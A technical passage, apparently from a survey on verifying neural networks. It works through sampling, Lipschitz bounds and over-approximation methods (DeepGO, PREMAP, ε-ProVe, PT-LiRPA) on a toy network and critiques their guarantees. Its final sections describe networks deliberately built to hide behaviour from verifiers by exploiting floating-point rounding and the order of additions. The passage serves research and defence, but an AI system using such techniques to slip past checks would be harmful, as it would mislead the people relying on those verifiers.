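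The number of points needed depends on the margin by which the property holds. The true minimum of −33 is 7 above the threshold, so any grid with 41r below 7 is certain to succeed, and the smallest such grid is 12 × 12. A coarser grid may succeed by luck. The lowest output on a 7 × 7 grid is −26.6, which gives a bound of −38.3, still above the threshold. To be certain of proving f > −35, where the margin is 2, a tester needs a 42 × 42 grid.

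### Proving a Lipschitz constant

The value 41 came from examining every linear piece of the toy network. The usual shortcut is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. In the maximum norm, a layer's bound is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any of its units. The toy network's bounds are 7, 6 and 3, and their product is 126. ReLUs don't increase the product because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input.

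Multiplying the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and adding up the products gives a closer bound of 65.

| Value of L | Source | Smallest grid certain to prove f > −40 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | every linear piece | 12 × 12 | 144 |
| 65 | sum over paths | 19 × 19 | 361 |
| 126 | product of layer norms | 37 × 37 | 1,369 |

All three values are sound, but the two larger ones allow for behaviour that the network doesn't have. The product of 126 assumes that both first-layer units can change by 7 when the inputs move by 1, although h₁ can change by at most 3. A proved upper bound on L is an over-approximation of the network's slopes instead of its outputs. A proof based on a Lipschitz constant therefore combines sampling with over-approximation, and a loose bound on L requires more points, nearly ten times as many here.

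Unlike the excess in a single pass over the whole region, this excess can be made arbitrarily small by adding points, since Lr shrinks with r. That works for two inputs but not for hundreds, because the number of points grows too fast with each added coordinate. For images, it is often more practical to test only the original image and use the constant L to certify a ball around it. For f > −30 at the toy network's centre, using a constant of 126 instead of 41 shrinks the ball's radius from 0.88 to 0.29.

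The bound can be much lower on a small part of the region. For example, where x₁ is at least 1 and x₂ is at most 0.5, h₂ is always off and the toy network's other units are always on, so the constant is exactly 18. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues give a sound method for bounding the constant on a given box. They note that a tight bound for all possible inputs is harder to compute, and that most networks probably don't have a low constant everywhere unless training enforces one. Attention has a finite constant on any bounded region but not over all inputs, because the effect of changing one factor of a product grows with the other factor.

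They aim to prove a weaker property, that the network's output is stable for most pairs of nearby inputs from a generative model. They divide the generative model's inputs into boxes, find a region that contains the model's outputs for each box, and bound the network's Lipschitz constant on that region. If the bound is low enough, they add the box's probability to a total. This total is a proved lower bound on how often the network is stable, with no sampling error, but it depends on the generative model describing real inputs well.

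### Cells with their own limits

In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) calculate a separate limit for each cell. Their "maximum sensitivity" is the furthest the output can move from its value at the cell's centre when the input moves by at most δ. For each layer, they find how far each unit's value could move and use the largest of these distances as the δ for the next layer. The activation function has to be monotonic, as ReLU and the sigmoid are, so that a unit's extreme outputs come from its extreme inputs.

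The toy network shows how much the limit varies. In the cell of the 12 × 12 grid centred on (11/6, 7/6), h₂ can rise by only 1/3, and the method bounds the movement of the output by 9. In the next cell up, centred on (11/6, 3/2), h₂ is on and can change by 7/6, and the bound rises to 21, which equals the global bound from the product of layer norms. The output actually moves by at most 3 in the first cell and about 6.83 in the second. So the method adapts to each cell but isn't always tighter than the global bound, and on this grid it would leave f > −40 unproved.

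Xiang and colleagues applied this approach to a network that predicts the position of the end of a two-jointed robot arm from its joint angles. They had trained the network on the arm's normal working range and wanted to prove that its predictions stayed within certain limits on a wider range too. With δ = 0.05, the result was inconclusive. They then tested 5,000 random inputs, and all of them passed, but this didn't prove the property for the remaining inputs. With δ = 0.02, which takes about 730 cells, they proved it. In a smaller example, they couldn't decide a property with 15 cells but proved it with 60.

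### DeepGO's search

A uniform grid spends as many points where the output is far above the threshold as where it is close. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, choose each point in the light of the previous ones. For one varying input, their tool DeepGO works as follows:

1. Run the network at both ends of the range.
2. From each tested output, draw lines that fall away at slope K, where K is a Lipschitz constant. The output can't go below them, and together they look like the teeth of a saw.
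3. Run the network at the tip of the lowest tooth, which replaces that tooth with two shallower ones.
4. Repeat until the lowest tip and the lowest tested output are within a chosen tolerance.

On the right-hand edge of the toy network's square, where x₁ = 2, the output f changes by at most 14 per unit of x₂. The outputs at the two ends are −18 and −12. Lines drawn inward from these values, falling at 14 per unit, meet at −43 near x₂ = 0.79, so these two runs don't prove f > −40. A third run at that point gives −28.7, which raises the lower bound to −35.9 on both sides of it. Three runs therefore prove f > −40 along the whole edge.

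When several inputs vary, DeepGO nests one search inside another. Each trial value of the first input requires a full search over the second, and so on. If every search took ten steps, a region with eight varying inputs would need 10^8 runs. Ruan and colleagues describe a way to share effort between the searches, but they acknowledge that the difficulty depends on how many inputs vary.

On six networks with two inputs and up to 1,000 hidden units, DeepGO took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds to find the output range. SHERLOCK, a tool based on mixed-integer programming, took between 1.9 seconds and almost ten minutes. Reluplex, an exact solver for ReLU networks, timed out on four of the six. The times for SHERLOCK and Reluplex come from an earlier paper that used a more powerful computer, so the comparison is approximate.

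Ruan and colleagues also analysed digit classifiers with up to 19 layers on images of 14 × 14 pixels, letting eight chosen pixels take any value. For one image of a zero, they report that the network's confidence in the right answer never falls below 74.36%, however those eight pixels change. This bound covers infinitely many images, all with the same values in the other 188 pixels.

"Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees" claims that DeepGO's performance doesn't depend on the size of the network. For the number of steps, this is true only if the Lipschitz constant K is held fixed. If K is computed as the product of the layer norms, it can grow exponentially with depth. For instance, 19 layers with a norm of 2 each give a K of over 500,000. The sawtooth lower bound would then be so steep that the search would need very closely spaced points.

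### When the constant comes from samples

Perhaps for this reason, Ruan and colleagues also offer a practical alternative that estimates K during the search. It multiplies the steepest slope between neighbouring tested points by a factor above 1. They argue that the search still converges, because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the number of points goes to infinity. But a real search stops after finitely many points, when the estimate may still be too low.

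This can give a badly wrong minimum on the toy network's right-hand edge. The slope between the two ends is only 1.5, because the output falls and then rises again between them. With a factor of 1.1, K is 1.65, and the lines meet at −18.3. The lowest tested output is −18, so a search with a tolerance of 0.5 would stop immediately. It would report a minimum between −18.3 and −18, but the true minimum on that edge is −33.

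*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same kind of estimate. These bounds may well be accurate, especially after many runs, but they aren't proofs. The 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues therefore lists CLEVER's kind of estimate under statistical guarantees, separately from methods that compute converging bounds.

### A grid around an image

The feature-picking game described earlier searches a grid of images spaced a step τ apart in each pixel. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows when such a grid gives the distance from an image to its nearest counterexample to within a known error. Each grid image represents all images within half a cell's diagonal, which is τ/2 in the maximum norm and √n · τ/2 in Euclidean distance for n pixels.

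A grid image can safely represent the images around it if its class outscores every other class by a large enough margin. If the scores of its class and a rival class have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, the margin between them can shrink by at most L₁ + L₂ per unit of distance, so it must be at least (L₁ + L₂) times half the diagonal of a grid cell. Wu and colleagues prove that if every grid image in the region meets this condition, the nearest counterexample on the grid is at most half a diagonal further away than the true nearest one.

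If the grid contains a counterexample, the condition will almost certainly fail at some grid image, however small τ is. Two neighbouring grid images will have different classes, so the margin between those classes has to fall to zero and reverse within a distance of τ. Both images can have the required margin only if it changes at the fastest possible rate all the way between them, and in Euclidean distance with more than one pixel, even the fastest rate isn't enough. The condition can still prove that a region contains no change of class, and a tester can shrink the region until every grid image in it meets the condition, which gives a guaranteed safe distance.

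Wu and colleagues' tool, DeepGame, uses Monte Carlo tree search to find an upper bound on the distance and A*, a systematic search, to find a lower bound. They acknowledge that a tight Lipschitz constant is hard to estimate. They assume that one exists and choose τ directly, so the guarantee holds only if the chosen τ is small enough.

### The corners of linear pieces

Verifying a ReLU network requires no constant if its linear pieces are known. Within each piece, the output is an affine function and the inputs form a polygon, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Every point in a polygon is a weighted average of its vertices, and an affine function gives that point the same weighted average of the vertices' outputs. Every output within the piece therefore lies between the lowest and highest outputs at its vertices.

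The toy network has five linear pieces on the square, with ten vertices between them:

| Position | Vertices and outputs |
|---|---|
| Corners of the square | (−2, −1): 2; (−2, 3): 18; (2, −1): −18; (2, 3): −12 |
| Edges of the square | (−4/3, −1): 0; (1/2, −1): 0; (2, 3/2): −33; (6/7, 3): 18.86; (−3/2, 3): 16.5 |
| Inside the square | (0, 0): 0 |

Ten runs therefore give the exact range, [−33, 18.86]. The four corners of the square include neither the minimum nor the maximum, which lie on the square's edges at points where h₂ or g₁ switches on.

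Finding the pieces takes most of the computation. Even a single piece can have far too many vertices to run the network on. A box of 784-pixel images, for example, has 2^784 corners. Linear programming finds the vertex with the lowest value without checking them all, but the verifier still has to solve one linear program for each piece.

*DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) lists the pieces by going through the network one unit at a time. For each unit, a solver checks whether it can be on and whether it can be off, given the choices made so far. If both are possible, the method splits the problem in two and continues with each case separately. It then proves the property on every piece that remains.

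The number of pieces depends heavily on the number of inputs. With one hidden layer, each unit divides the input space along a flat boundary. A hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 parts, so a network with two inputs and a hundred hidden units has at most 5,051 pieces, although there are 2^100 ways for the units to be on or off. With a hundred or more inputs, all 2^100 combinations can occur.

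Trained networks often have fewer pieces than theory allows. Girard-Satabin and colleagues counted the pieces in small networks trained to multiply up to eight numbers. Most networks had one or two orders of magnitude fewer than an existing theoretical estimate, which is well below 2ⁿ for n units. The count still seemed to grow exponentially with network size, though the larger networks also had more inputs. The pieces varied greatly in size. In some networks, very few pieces contained almost 70% of 10,000 random inputs, so proving the property on those pieces would cover most of the region.

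Listing the pieces was often a poor way to verify these networks. For a network with seven inputs, listing the pieces took 227 seconds and checking them took another 17, while a solver given the whole problem needed 0.05 seconds. DISCO did better on a network that detects obstacles in 7 × 7 pixel images, finishing in about 23 minutes, while the direct approach had not finished after almost three hours. The list can also be reused for other properties, because the pieces stay the same.

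Girard-Satabin and colleagues also tried a training method that favours larger pieces. In some cases it cut the number of pieces by one or two orders of magnitude, with some loss of accuracy. But it wasn't reliable, and for one network with four inputs, listing the pieces took 17 seconds after this training, compared with 0.7 seconds after ordinary training.

### Monotone networks

A network is monotone if raising any one input never lowers the output. On a box, a monotone network's output is lowest at the corner where every input has its lowest value and highest at the opposite corner. Running the network at these two corners gives the exact range of its output, however many inputs it has. If the output falls as some inputs rise, the same argument works with the ends of those inputs' ranges swapped.

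One way to guarantee this is to use only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease, since every layer then preserves the order of its inputs. This restriction suits some tasks, such as credit scoring, where the score shouldn't fall if the applicant's income rises and nothing else changes, but not digit recognition, where darkening a pixel may count for or against a 7 depending on the other pixels.

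Robustness also depends on the margin, the difference between two classes' scores, which may not be monotone even when both scores are. A verifier can subtract the rival class's score at the upper corner from the original class's score at the lower corner. This gives a sound lower bound on the margin, but the bound may be lower than the true minimum because no single input is at both corners.

A network that isn't monotone overall may still be monotone in some inputs on part of the region. On the toy network, wherever x₁ is at least 6/7, the output falls as x₁ rises, whatever the value of x₂. The lowest output on that strip is therefore on the right-hand edge of the square, so the three runs that proved f > −40 along that edge also prove it for the whole strip, which is more than a quarter of the square.

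## Can sampling and over-approximation be combined?

Several tools combine sampling with over-approximation, and whether the result is still a proof depends on how the tool uses its samples. If samples only suggest a bound and a separate calculation proves it, the verifier stays sound. If the calculation uses a sampled bound that hasn't been proved, the verifier can report that a false property is true. At best, such a verifier comes with a limit on how often this happens.

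### Fitting a bound to samples and then proving it

VeriVis could list every rotated version of a photograph because it rounded each pixel's position to a whole number. Image software often interpolates instead, making each pixel of the rotated image a weighted average of four neighbouring pixels in the original. The weights change continuously with the angle, so there is no short list of images to check.

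A verifier can still treat each pixel's value as a function of the rotation angle and bound that function. The simplest bounds are the pixel's lowest and highest values, but even a small rotation can put these far apart. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) instead bounds each pixel above and below with linear functions of the angle. All the pixels' bounds then depend on the same angle, which limits how much the verifier can combine one pixel's value at one angle with another's at a different angle.

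Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, build on this method. For an upper bound, it works as follows:

1. Pick random angles and compute the pixel's value at each.
2. Use a linear program to find the line that is at or above all these values with the smallest average gap.
3. Prove a limit on how far the pixel's value rises above the line anywhere in the range, using a Lipschitz constant and branch and bound.
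4. Raise the line by that amount.

A sideways shift is a simpler example than a rotation. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and the image moves left by t pixels, where t is between 0 and 2. The first pixel's value rises linearly from 0.2 to 0.8 at t = 1, then falls linearly to 0.4 at t = 2. With samples at t = 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, the best linear upper bound on the samples is 0.45 + 0.1t. At t = 1 this gives 0.55, which is below the true value of 0.8, because no sample landed near the peak.

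The Lipschitz step corrects this. The pixel's value equals the line at t = 0.5 and t = 1.5, and the difference between them changes by at most 0.5 per unit of t, so between those points the value is at most 0.25 above the line. Raising the line to 0.7 + 0.1t makes it sound for every shift in the range. A worse choice of samples might have given a looser line, but it would still have been sound.

Batten and colleagues use several lines on each side. They divide the range of angles into parts and fit a line to the samples in each part, keeping every line on the correct side of all the samples. In the example, two upper lines follow the pixel's value exactly. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds is 0.6 with an interval, 0.5 with one line on each side, and 0.25 with two upper lines and one lower line. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, their method settled up to 32% more problems than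 earlier methods.

The same approach works for activation functions that have no convenient formula for their bounding lines. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero, is one example. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) and *SOL* (Biktairov and Deshmukh, 2023) fit lines to sampled values of such functions. According to Marzari and colleagues, a logical solver then certifies that the lines are valid. The solver only has to consider a function of one variable, which is far easier than reasoning about the whole network.

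An engineer can also learn a whole abstraction this way. They train a small ReLU network on samples from a more complicated system, then use a solver to search for an input on which the two differ by more than some δ. If the solver proves that there is none, the small network's output widened by δ in each direction contains the system's true output. If it finds such an input, the engineer adds it to the training data and tries again. The solver has to analyze the original system, so this is worthwhile mainly when checking the error is much easier than verifying the property directly.

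Samples can also guide the choice between bounds that are already sound. *A Tale of Two Approximations* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses random sampling and gradient descent to estimate the range of inputs that each activation function receives. The method pairs this estimate, which may be too narrow, with a proved range that may be too wide. Suppose a sigmoid unit's proved range is [−2, 2] but all its sampled inputs lie between 1 and 2. The standard upper line, which touches the curve at z = 0.92, is 0.054 too high at z = 2. A tangent at z = 1.5 is only 0.011 too high there, though its error at z = −2 grows from 0 to 0.18. Both lines lie above the curve on the whole proved range, so the verifier's answer is sound even if misleading samples led it to pick the worse line.

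### Attacking before proving

Many verifiers begin with an attack such as PGD and start branching only if it fails. Neither step relies on the other's result, so the verifier stays sound. On the toy network, an attack that reaches −33 refutes f > t for every t ≥ −33, and CROWN's bound of −42 proves it for every t < −42. Only the thresholds in between need branching, and if the verifier runs out of time there, the only sound answer is "unknown".

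### PREMAP

When a property fails on part of the region, an engineer may want to know which inputs in the region still satisfy it. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) approximates this set, called the preimage. For f ≥ −30 on the toy network, the preimage is the whole square except for a thin triangle against the right-hand edge. PREMAP builds one set inside the preimage and another that contains it, each made of polytopes (flat-sided shapes) that don't overlap.

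The polytopes come from linear bounds on the output. If f is at least a·x + c throughout the region, every input where a·x + c ≥ −30 satisfies the property, and these inputs form a polytope inside the preimage. An upper bound gives a polytope that contains the preimage, because any input where the upper bound is below −30 violates the property.

The best bound for this purpose can be one that an ordinary verifier would reject. On the toy network, setting the slope of the lower line for h₂ to 0 gives the bound −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875, which is below −30 everywhere on the square, so the inner polytope is empty. Slope 1 gives −10x₁ + 10.125x₂ − 35.875. Its minimum is much worse, −66 instead of −42, but it proves the property on 60% of the square. Cutting the square at x₂ = 1 and using slope 0 below the cut and slope 1 above it raises this to 93%, while the property actually holds on 99.6%.

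PREMAP therefore tunes its bounds to increase the volume of the inner set, or to reduce that of the outer one. Computing a polytope's exact volume is expensive, so it uses random samples for four decisions:

- which part of the region to split next, by estimating where the approximation is furthest from the preimage
- which input or ReLU unit to split on
- which slopes to use, including the multipliers from β-CROWN
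- when to stop, by comparing the estimated volume with a target.

Early inner polytopes are often empty, as on the toy network, and counting the samples inside an empty polytope doesn't help choose where to cut. PREMAP therefore gives partial credit to samples that nearly satisfy the bounds. On three small controllers, this halved the average computation time for the inner set.

The inner polytopes are sound regardless of these decisions, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. An unlucky sample can make PREMAP split the wrong part or stop too early, but every input in the inner set still satisfies the property.

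On a small network that assigns cars to four parking lots, an exact method took 53 minutes on average to compute the preimage. PREMAP took about a second to cover more than 90% of it. On a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 100 units, where every pixel could change by up to 0.09, PREMAP reached its target of 75% coverage in about six minutes.

These percentages are estimated from samples. In one test, α,β-CROWN could not determine whether the digit classifier was robust to changes of 0.04. PREMAP took three seconds to cover 100% of that box with two polytopes, "up to sampling error". This doesn't prove robustness, because random samples could easily miss a sliver of the box outside the polytopes. Minimising each linear bound over its part of the box would show whether such a sliver exists.

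The same gap affects PREMAP when it is used to prove that at least a given fraction of a region satisfies a property. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as exact rather than statistical, but their proof assumes exact volumes and their published algorithm estimates them. In two of their three tests, the target was 90% and the tool stopped at 90.0%. With 10,000 samples, an estimate near 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the true volume could be slightly below the target. Computing the volumes exactly would restore the proof, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of inputs.

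### ε-ProVe

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, also map the safe part of a region, but without over-approximation. Computing an exact map is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so it is infeasible for large networks. Their tool, ε-ProVe, approximates the map with boxes whose sides are at least ε long.

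For each box, ε-ProVe runs the network on n random points. It labels the box safe if every point satisfies the property and unsafe if none does. If only some do, it splits the box and samples the parts. It estimates the safe volume as the total volume of the boxes labeled safe.

A "safe" label depends only on the lowest sampled output, so the one-sided formula 1 − Rⁿ is correct here. But a box labelled safe can contain counterexamples. For example, if ε-ProVe drew 459 samples from the toy network's whole square, it would label the whole square safe for f > −30 about 15% of the time.

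Those 459 samples give 99% confidence for one box at a time. For 99% confidence in 1,000 boxes at once, each box needs 1,146.

ε-ProVe's uncertainty is of a different kind from PREMAP's. PREMAP's inner polytopes contain only safe inputs, but their total volume is an estimate. ε-ProVe's boxes have a known volume, but some of the inputs in them may be unsafe. An engineer who wants to confine a controller to situations where it can't fail needs PREMAP's kind of set. To compare two networks, or to find areas that need more training data, ε-ProVe's map may be enough, and it requires only runs of the network.

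### PT-LiRPA's sampled ranges

PT-LiRPA, the method that Marzari and colleagues illustrate with the toy network, uses sampled bounds inside a verifier. CROWN draws each hidden unit's lines from a proven range of inputs to that unit. PT-LiRPA instead runs the network on random points and uses the lowest and highest inputs that the unit received. The rest of the calculation is the same, so the method can also be added to α-CROWN and CROWN's other successors.

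With 10,000 samples on the toy network, the upper end of v₁'s range drops from 28 to about 21.9, and the lower bound on the output rises from −42 to −34.4. This is enough to conclude that f > −35, a true bound that tuning the slopes cannot prove. But v₁ can reach 22, so the upper line for g₁ is slightly too low for a few inputs. The output bound is still correct because the relaxations of the other units are loose enough to make up for the error, but this is not guaranteed on another network.

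Marzari and colleagues first give a guarantee about volume. The user chooses a coverage R and a confidence ψ. If the network has m hidden units and the method takes at least

ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

samples for each, then with probability ψ the final linear bound holds on at least a fraction R of the region.

This depends on their Lemma 3.1, which, as noted earlier, wrongly uses the one-sided formula for a range with two sampled ends. With 1,024 hidden units and 350,000 samples, correcting the formula lowers the coverage guaranteed at 99% confidence from 96.6% to 95.8%. More samples would make up the difference, so the error doesn't undermine the approach.

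A more serious weakness is that, for a claim about volume, the same samples give a much stronger guarantee without the verifier's linear bounds. If all 350,000 sampled outputs satisfy the property, plain random testing gives 99% confidence that at most 0.0013% of the region violates it, whereas PT-LiRPA's first guarantee allows up to 4.2%.

### Extending the guarantee to every input

The indirect approach could be worthwhile if it led to a statement about every input in the region. To make such a statement, Marzari and colleagues need to bound how far each sampled range can fall short of the true range.

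Theorem 3.5 of Marzari and colleagues uses a Lipschitz constant L. If a sample lands within Δ/L of the input point where a unit has its minimum, the sampled minimum is off by at most Δ. The chance of landing there shrinks exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and they acknowledge that the bound can become too loose to be useful. The bound is also somewhat optimistic as stated, because the proof counts the full volume of a ball around the minimum. If the minimum is at a corner of a d-dimensional box, only 1/2^d of a small ball lies inside the box.

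They therefore turn to extreme value theory, and widen each end of a sampled range by a correction. At the lower end this is

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1)

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two lowest sampled values, p is the permitted chance of error, and a describes how the values thin out towards the minimum. The method estimates a from the samples. The intuition is that if the two lowest values are close together, the true minimum is probably not far below them. With two ends for each of m units, all the corrected ranges are right with probability at least 1 − 2mp, and the output bound then holds for every input.

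On the toy network, the corrections move the lower bound from −34.4 to −34.91, which still supports f > −35. Applying the corrections directly to the output gives [−34.02, 18.83], which misses the true maximum of about 18.86. Marzari and colleagues report this miss and cite it as a reason to combine sampling with linear bounds, whose slack can compensate for such errors.

There is reason to doubt the 99% figure, however, because the extreme-value result holds in the limit of infinitely many samples and doesn't give the number of samples needed for a particular network.

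The exponent in the correction also appears to be wrong. Suppose the share of inputs whose value is within t of the minimum l* grows like t^a for small t. Given Y₂, the lowest value Y₁ is a random draw from the values below Y₂, so ((Y₁ − l*)/(Y₂ − l*))^a is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A correction that is large enough with probability 1 − p therefore needs the exponent −1/a, but the printed formula has −a. With p = 0.01, the printed correction is large enough 96% of the time if a = 2, but only 37% of the time if a = 10.

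The value of p matters even more. For 99% confidence over 1,024 hidden units, p can be at most 0.01/2,048, or about 0.000005. Marzari and colleagues report that, for one of their MNIST networks, the correction averages 8.78% of the smallest sampled value at p = 0.01. The correction grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, so at the smaller p it would average about 180 times the smallest sampled value. Ranges that wide would usually be looser than the proved ones. Marzari and colleagues state that their later experiments meet the 99% requirement, but this is hard to reconcile with the gains they report.

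Branching adds to the problem because PT-LiRPA estimates new ranges for every part it creates, but its stated confidence includes the risk of error only once. If each set of ranges has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 100 sets is wrong could be as high as 100%.

A small constructed network shows what can go wrong. It has 784 pixels, and each one's change, measured as a fraction of the largest change allowed, runs from −1 to 1. Let S be the sum of these changes, and let the output be

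f = 1 − ReLU(−392 − S)

If every pixel decreases by the maximum allowed amount, S is −784 and f is −391, so f > 0 is false. At random points the changes mostly cancel, and the ReLU's input stays between about −467 and −317 over 350,000 samples. With p = 0.01, the printed correction would typically raise the upper end by about 100, so the unit would still appear to be off everywhere in the region. PT-LiRPA would then compute f = 1 on the whole region. A PGD attack from the original image would also fail, because the gradient is zero wherever the unit is off. CROWN would compute that the unit's input can reach 392, and would not report the property as proved.

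Trained networks are unlikely to contain such an extreme unit, but the example satisfies the volume guarantee because nearly all of the region is safe. For both ε-ProVe and PT-LiRPA's first guarantee, "99% confidence" limits the chance that an unlucky sample misses a large unsafe share. Even when the claim is correct, the region can still contain a counterexample. Only PT-LiRPA's extended guarantee would rule one out, and only if the corrections are large enough.

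### PT-LiRPA's results

Marzari and colleagues compared the largest change per pixel that different methods could certify, averaged over ten images for each of seven networks. PROVEN, one of the two probabilistic methods in the comparison, combines linear bounds with inequalities like Hoeffding's. The other is randomized smoothing. These are four of the seven networks:

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomized smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
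|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

PT-LiRPA's largest gains were on the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, where it certified a change 3.31 times as large as PROVEN did, and on the sigmoid network, where its certified change was 2.26 times as large as smoothing's. On the seven-layer network, smoothing certified a larger change than PT-LiRPA. The PROVEN figures come from its original paper because its code was not available, and smoothing certifies a smoothed classifier instead of the network itself. A larger certified change is an improvement only if the network is robust to it, and the comparison includes no exact results to confirm this.

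A separate test on one MNIST image provides better evidence. An exact solver computed the true range of each of the ten outputs. For every output, PT-LiRPA's range contained the true range and was narrower than α-CROWN's. For one output, the true range was [36.94, 39.06], PT-LiRPA gave [36.66, 39.33] and α-CROWN gave [36.38, 39.45].

They also added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran both versions on problems from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions:

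| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN: safe / unsafe / unknown | Time | With PT-LiRPA: safe / unsafe / unknown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property | 42 / 3 / 0 | 26 s | 42 / 3 / 0 | 16 s |
| TLL networks | 15 / 17 / 0 | 90 s | 15 / 17 / 0 | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10, uneven brightness | 69 / 1 / 2 | 1,554 s | 71 / 1 / 0 | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 15 / 3 / 6 | 1,430 s | 21 / 3 / 0 | 426 s |

PT-LiRPA resolved all eight problems that α,β-CROWN had left unresolved, and it was more than three times as fast on the two image benchmarks. The two tools agreed on every problem that α,β-CROWN resolved. But their agreement on the 24 unsafe problems is weak evidence that the sampled ranges are reliable, because PT-LiRPA first searches for a counterexample with a PGD attack and doesn't use the ranges if it finds one. A harder test would use false properties whose counterexamples PGD can't find.

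Marzari and colleagues describe the loss of confidence as 0.01%, but moving from certainty to 99% confidence allows a 1% chance of error for each answer. At that rate, one or two of the 149 "safe" answers in the table could be false. Any false answers are most likely to be among the eight new ones, because no sound verifier has confirmed them.

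## Can a sound verifier still be wrong?

A verifier based on a correct theorem can still certify a property that the running network doesn't have. The theorem applies to a network that computes with real numbers, but the network people use runs on a computer, which rounds most of its results. The verifier is also a program, so it may round too, and it may contain bugs.

### How the order of additions changes an output

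Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three, and a unit adds 100, 0.4 and −100. In that order, the first addition gives 100.4, which the machine rounds to 100, so the final result is 0. If the machine adds 100 and −100 first, the result is 0.4. If the network's predicted class depends on whether this sum is positive, it also depends on the order of the additions.

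Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Even with the same weights, the order of a network's additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and on some systems it varies from run to run.

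Rounding errors are usually tiny. The toy network's lowest output is −33, which is 7 above the threshold in the property f > −40. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near −33 are only about 0.000004 apart, so rounding can't change whether the property holds. Rounding matters when a property holds by a very small margin, or when someone has designed the network to be sensitive to rounding.

### Counterexamples inside certified regions

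In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for properties with very small margins. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a commercial mixed-integer solver, and two small, robustly trained image classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. For each classifier, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified and adjusted their brightness until MIPVerify only just certified them. They then searched each certified region for an input that the running network misclassified.

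They repeated the search for five ways of computing the network's convolutions, all available in PyTorch. Of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, 82 had a counterexample inside the certified region (16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10). Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, had the most, with 32.

The brightness adjustment makes these rates a poor guide to ordinary images. But a complete verifier is supposed to be correct however small the margin, and an attacker who can choose the image can also search for one with a small margin.

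Over-approximation gave some accidental protection against false proofs. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the adjusted ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove a property with almost no margin. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network as well as the input, they made CROWN certify a false property too, and they found counterexamples on all five implementations.

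### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Someone who supplies a network has more freedom than someone who supplies only an image. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network with hidden behaviour that some verifiers missed because of numerical errors in their mixed-integer solver.

Szász and colleagues instead exploited the difference between the mathematical network and the deployed one. They took an MNIST classifier and added hidden behaviour that appears only when the computer uses a particular precision or adds numbers in certain orders. In one case, when run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, the altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one by one.

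They then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three set-ups, on the first 100 MNIST test images. A verifier "caught" the hidden behaviour if it certified none of the images. The three networks that respond to the order of additions are numbered from easiest to hardest to catch:

| Verifier | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | 2021 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
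| MN-BaB | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN (three set-ups) | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught in two, untested in one |
| GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| DeepPoly | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefinePoly | missed | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepZ | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed | no result |

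Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the second order-sensitive network to luck, because some verifiers happened to use wider intervals or a different order of additions. Many of the wrong certificates may well have been true of the mathematical network, in which the hidden behaviour stays off, but they did not protect anyone running the network on a machine that turns that behaviour on.

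The result for the third order-sensitive network is more debatable. Its hidden behaviour didn't appear in any of the eight combinations of library, hardware and batch size that Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because it is very hard to list every order a complex system might use. A manufacturer that trains its own network and controls the machine has much less reason to worry than a company that relies on a verifier to screen networks from strangers.

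### Testing a verifier with planted counterexamples

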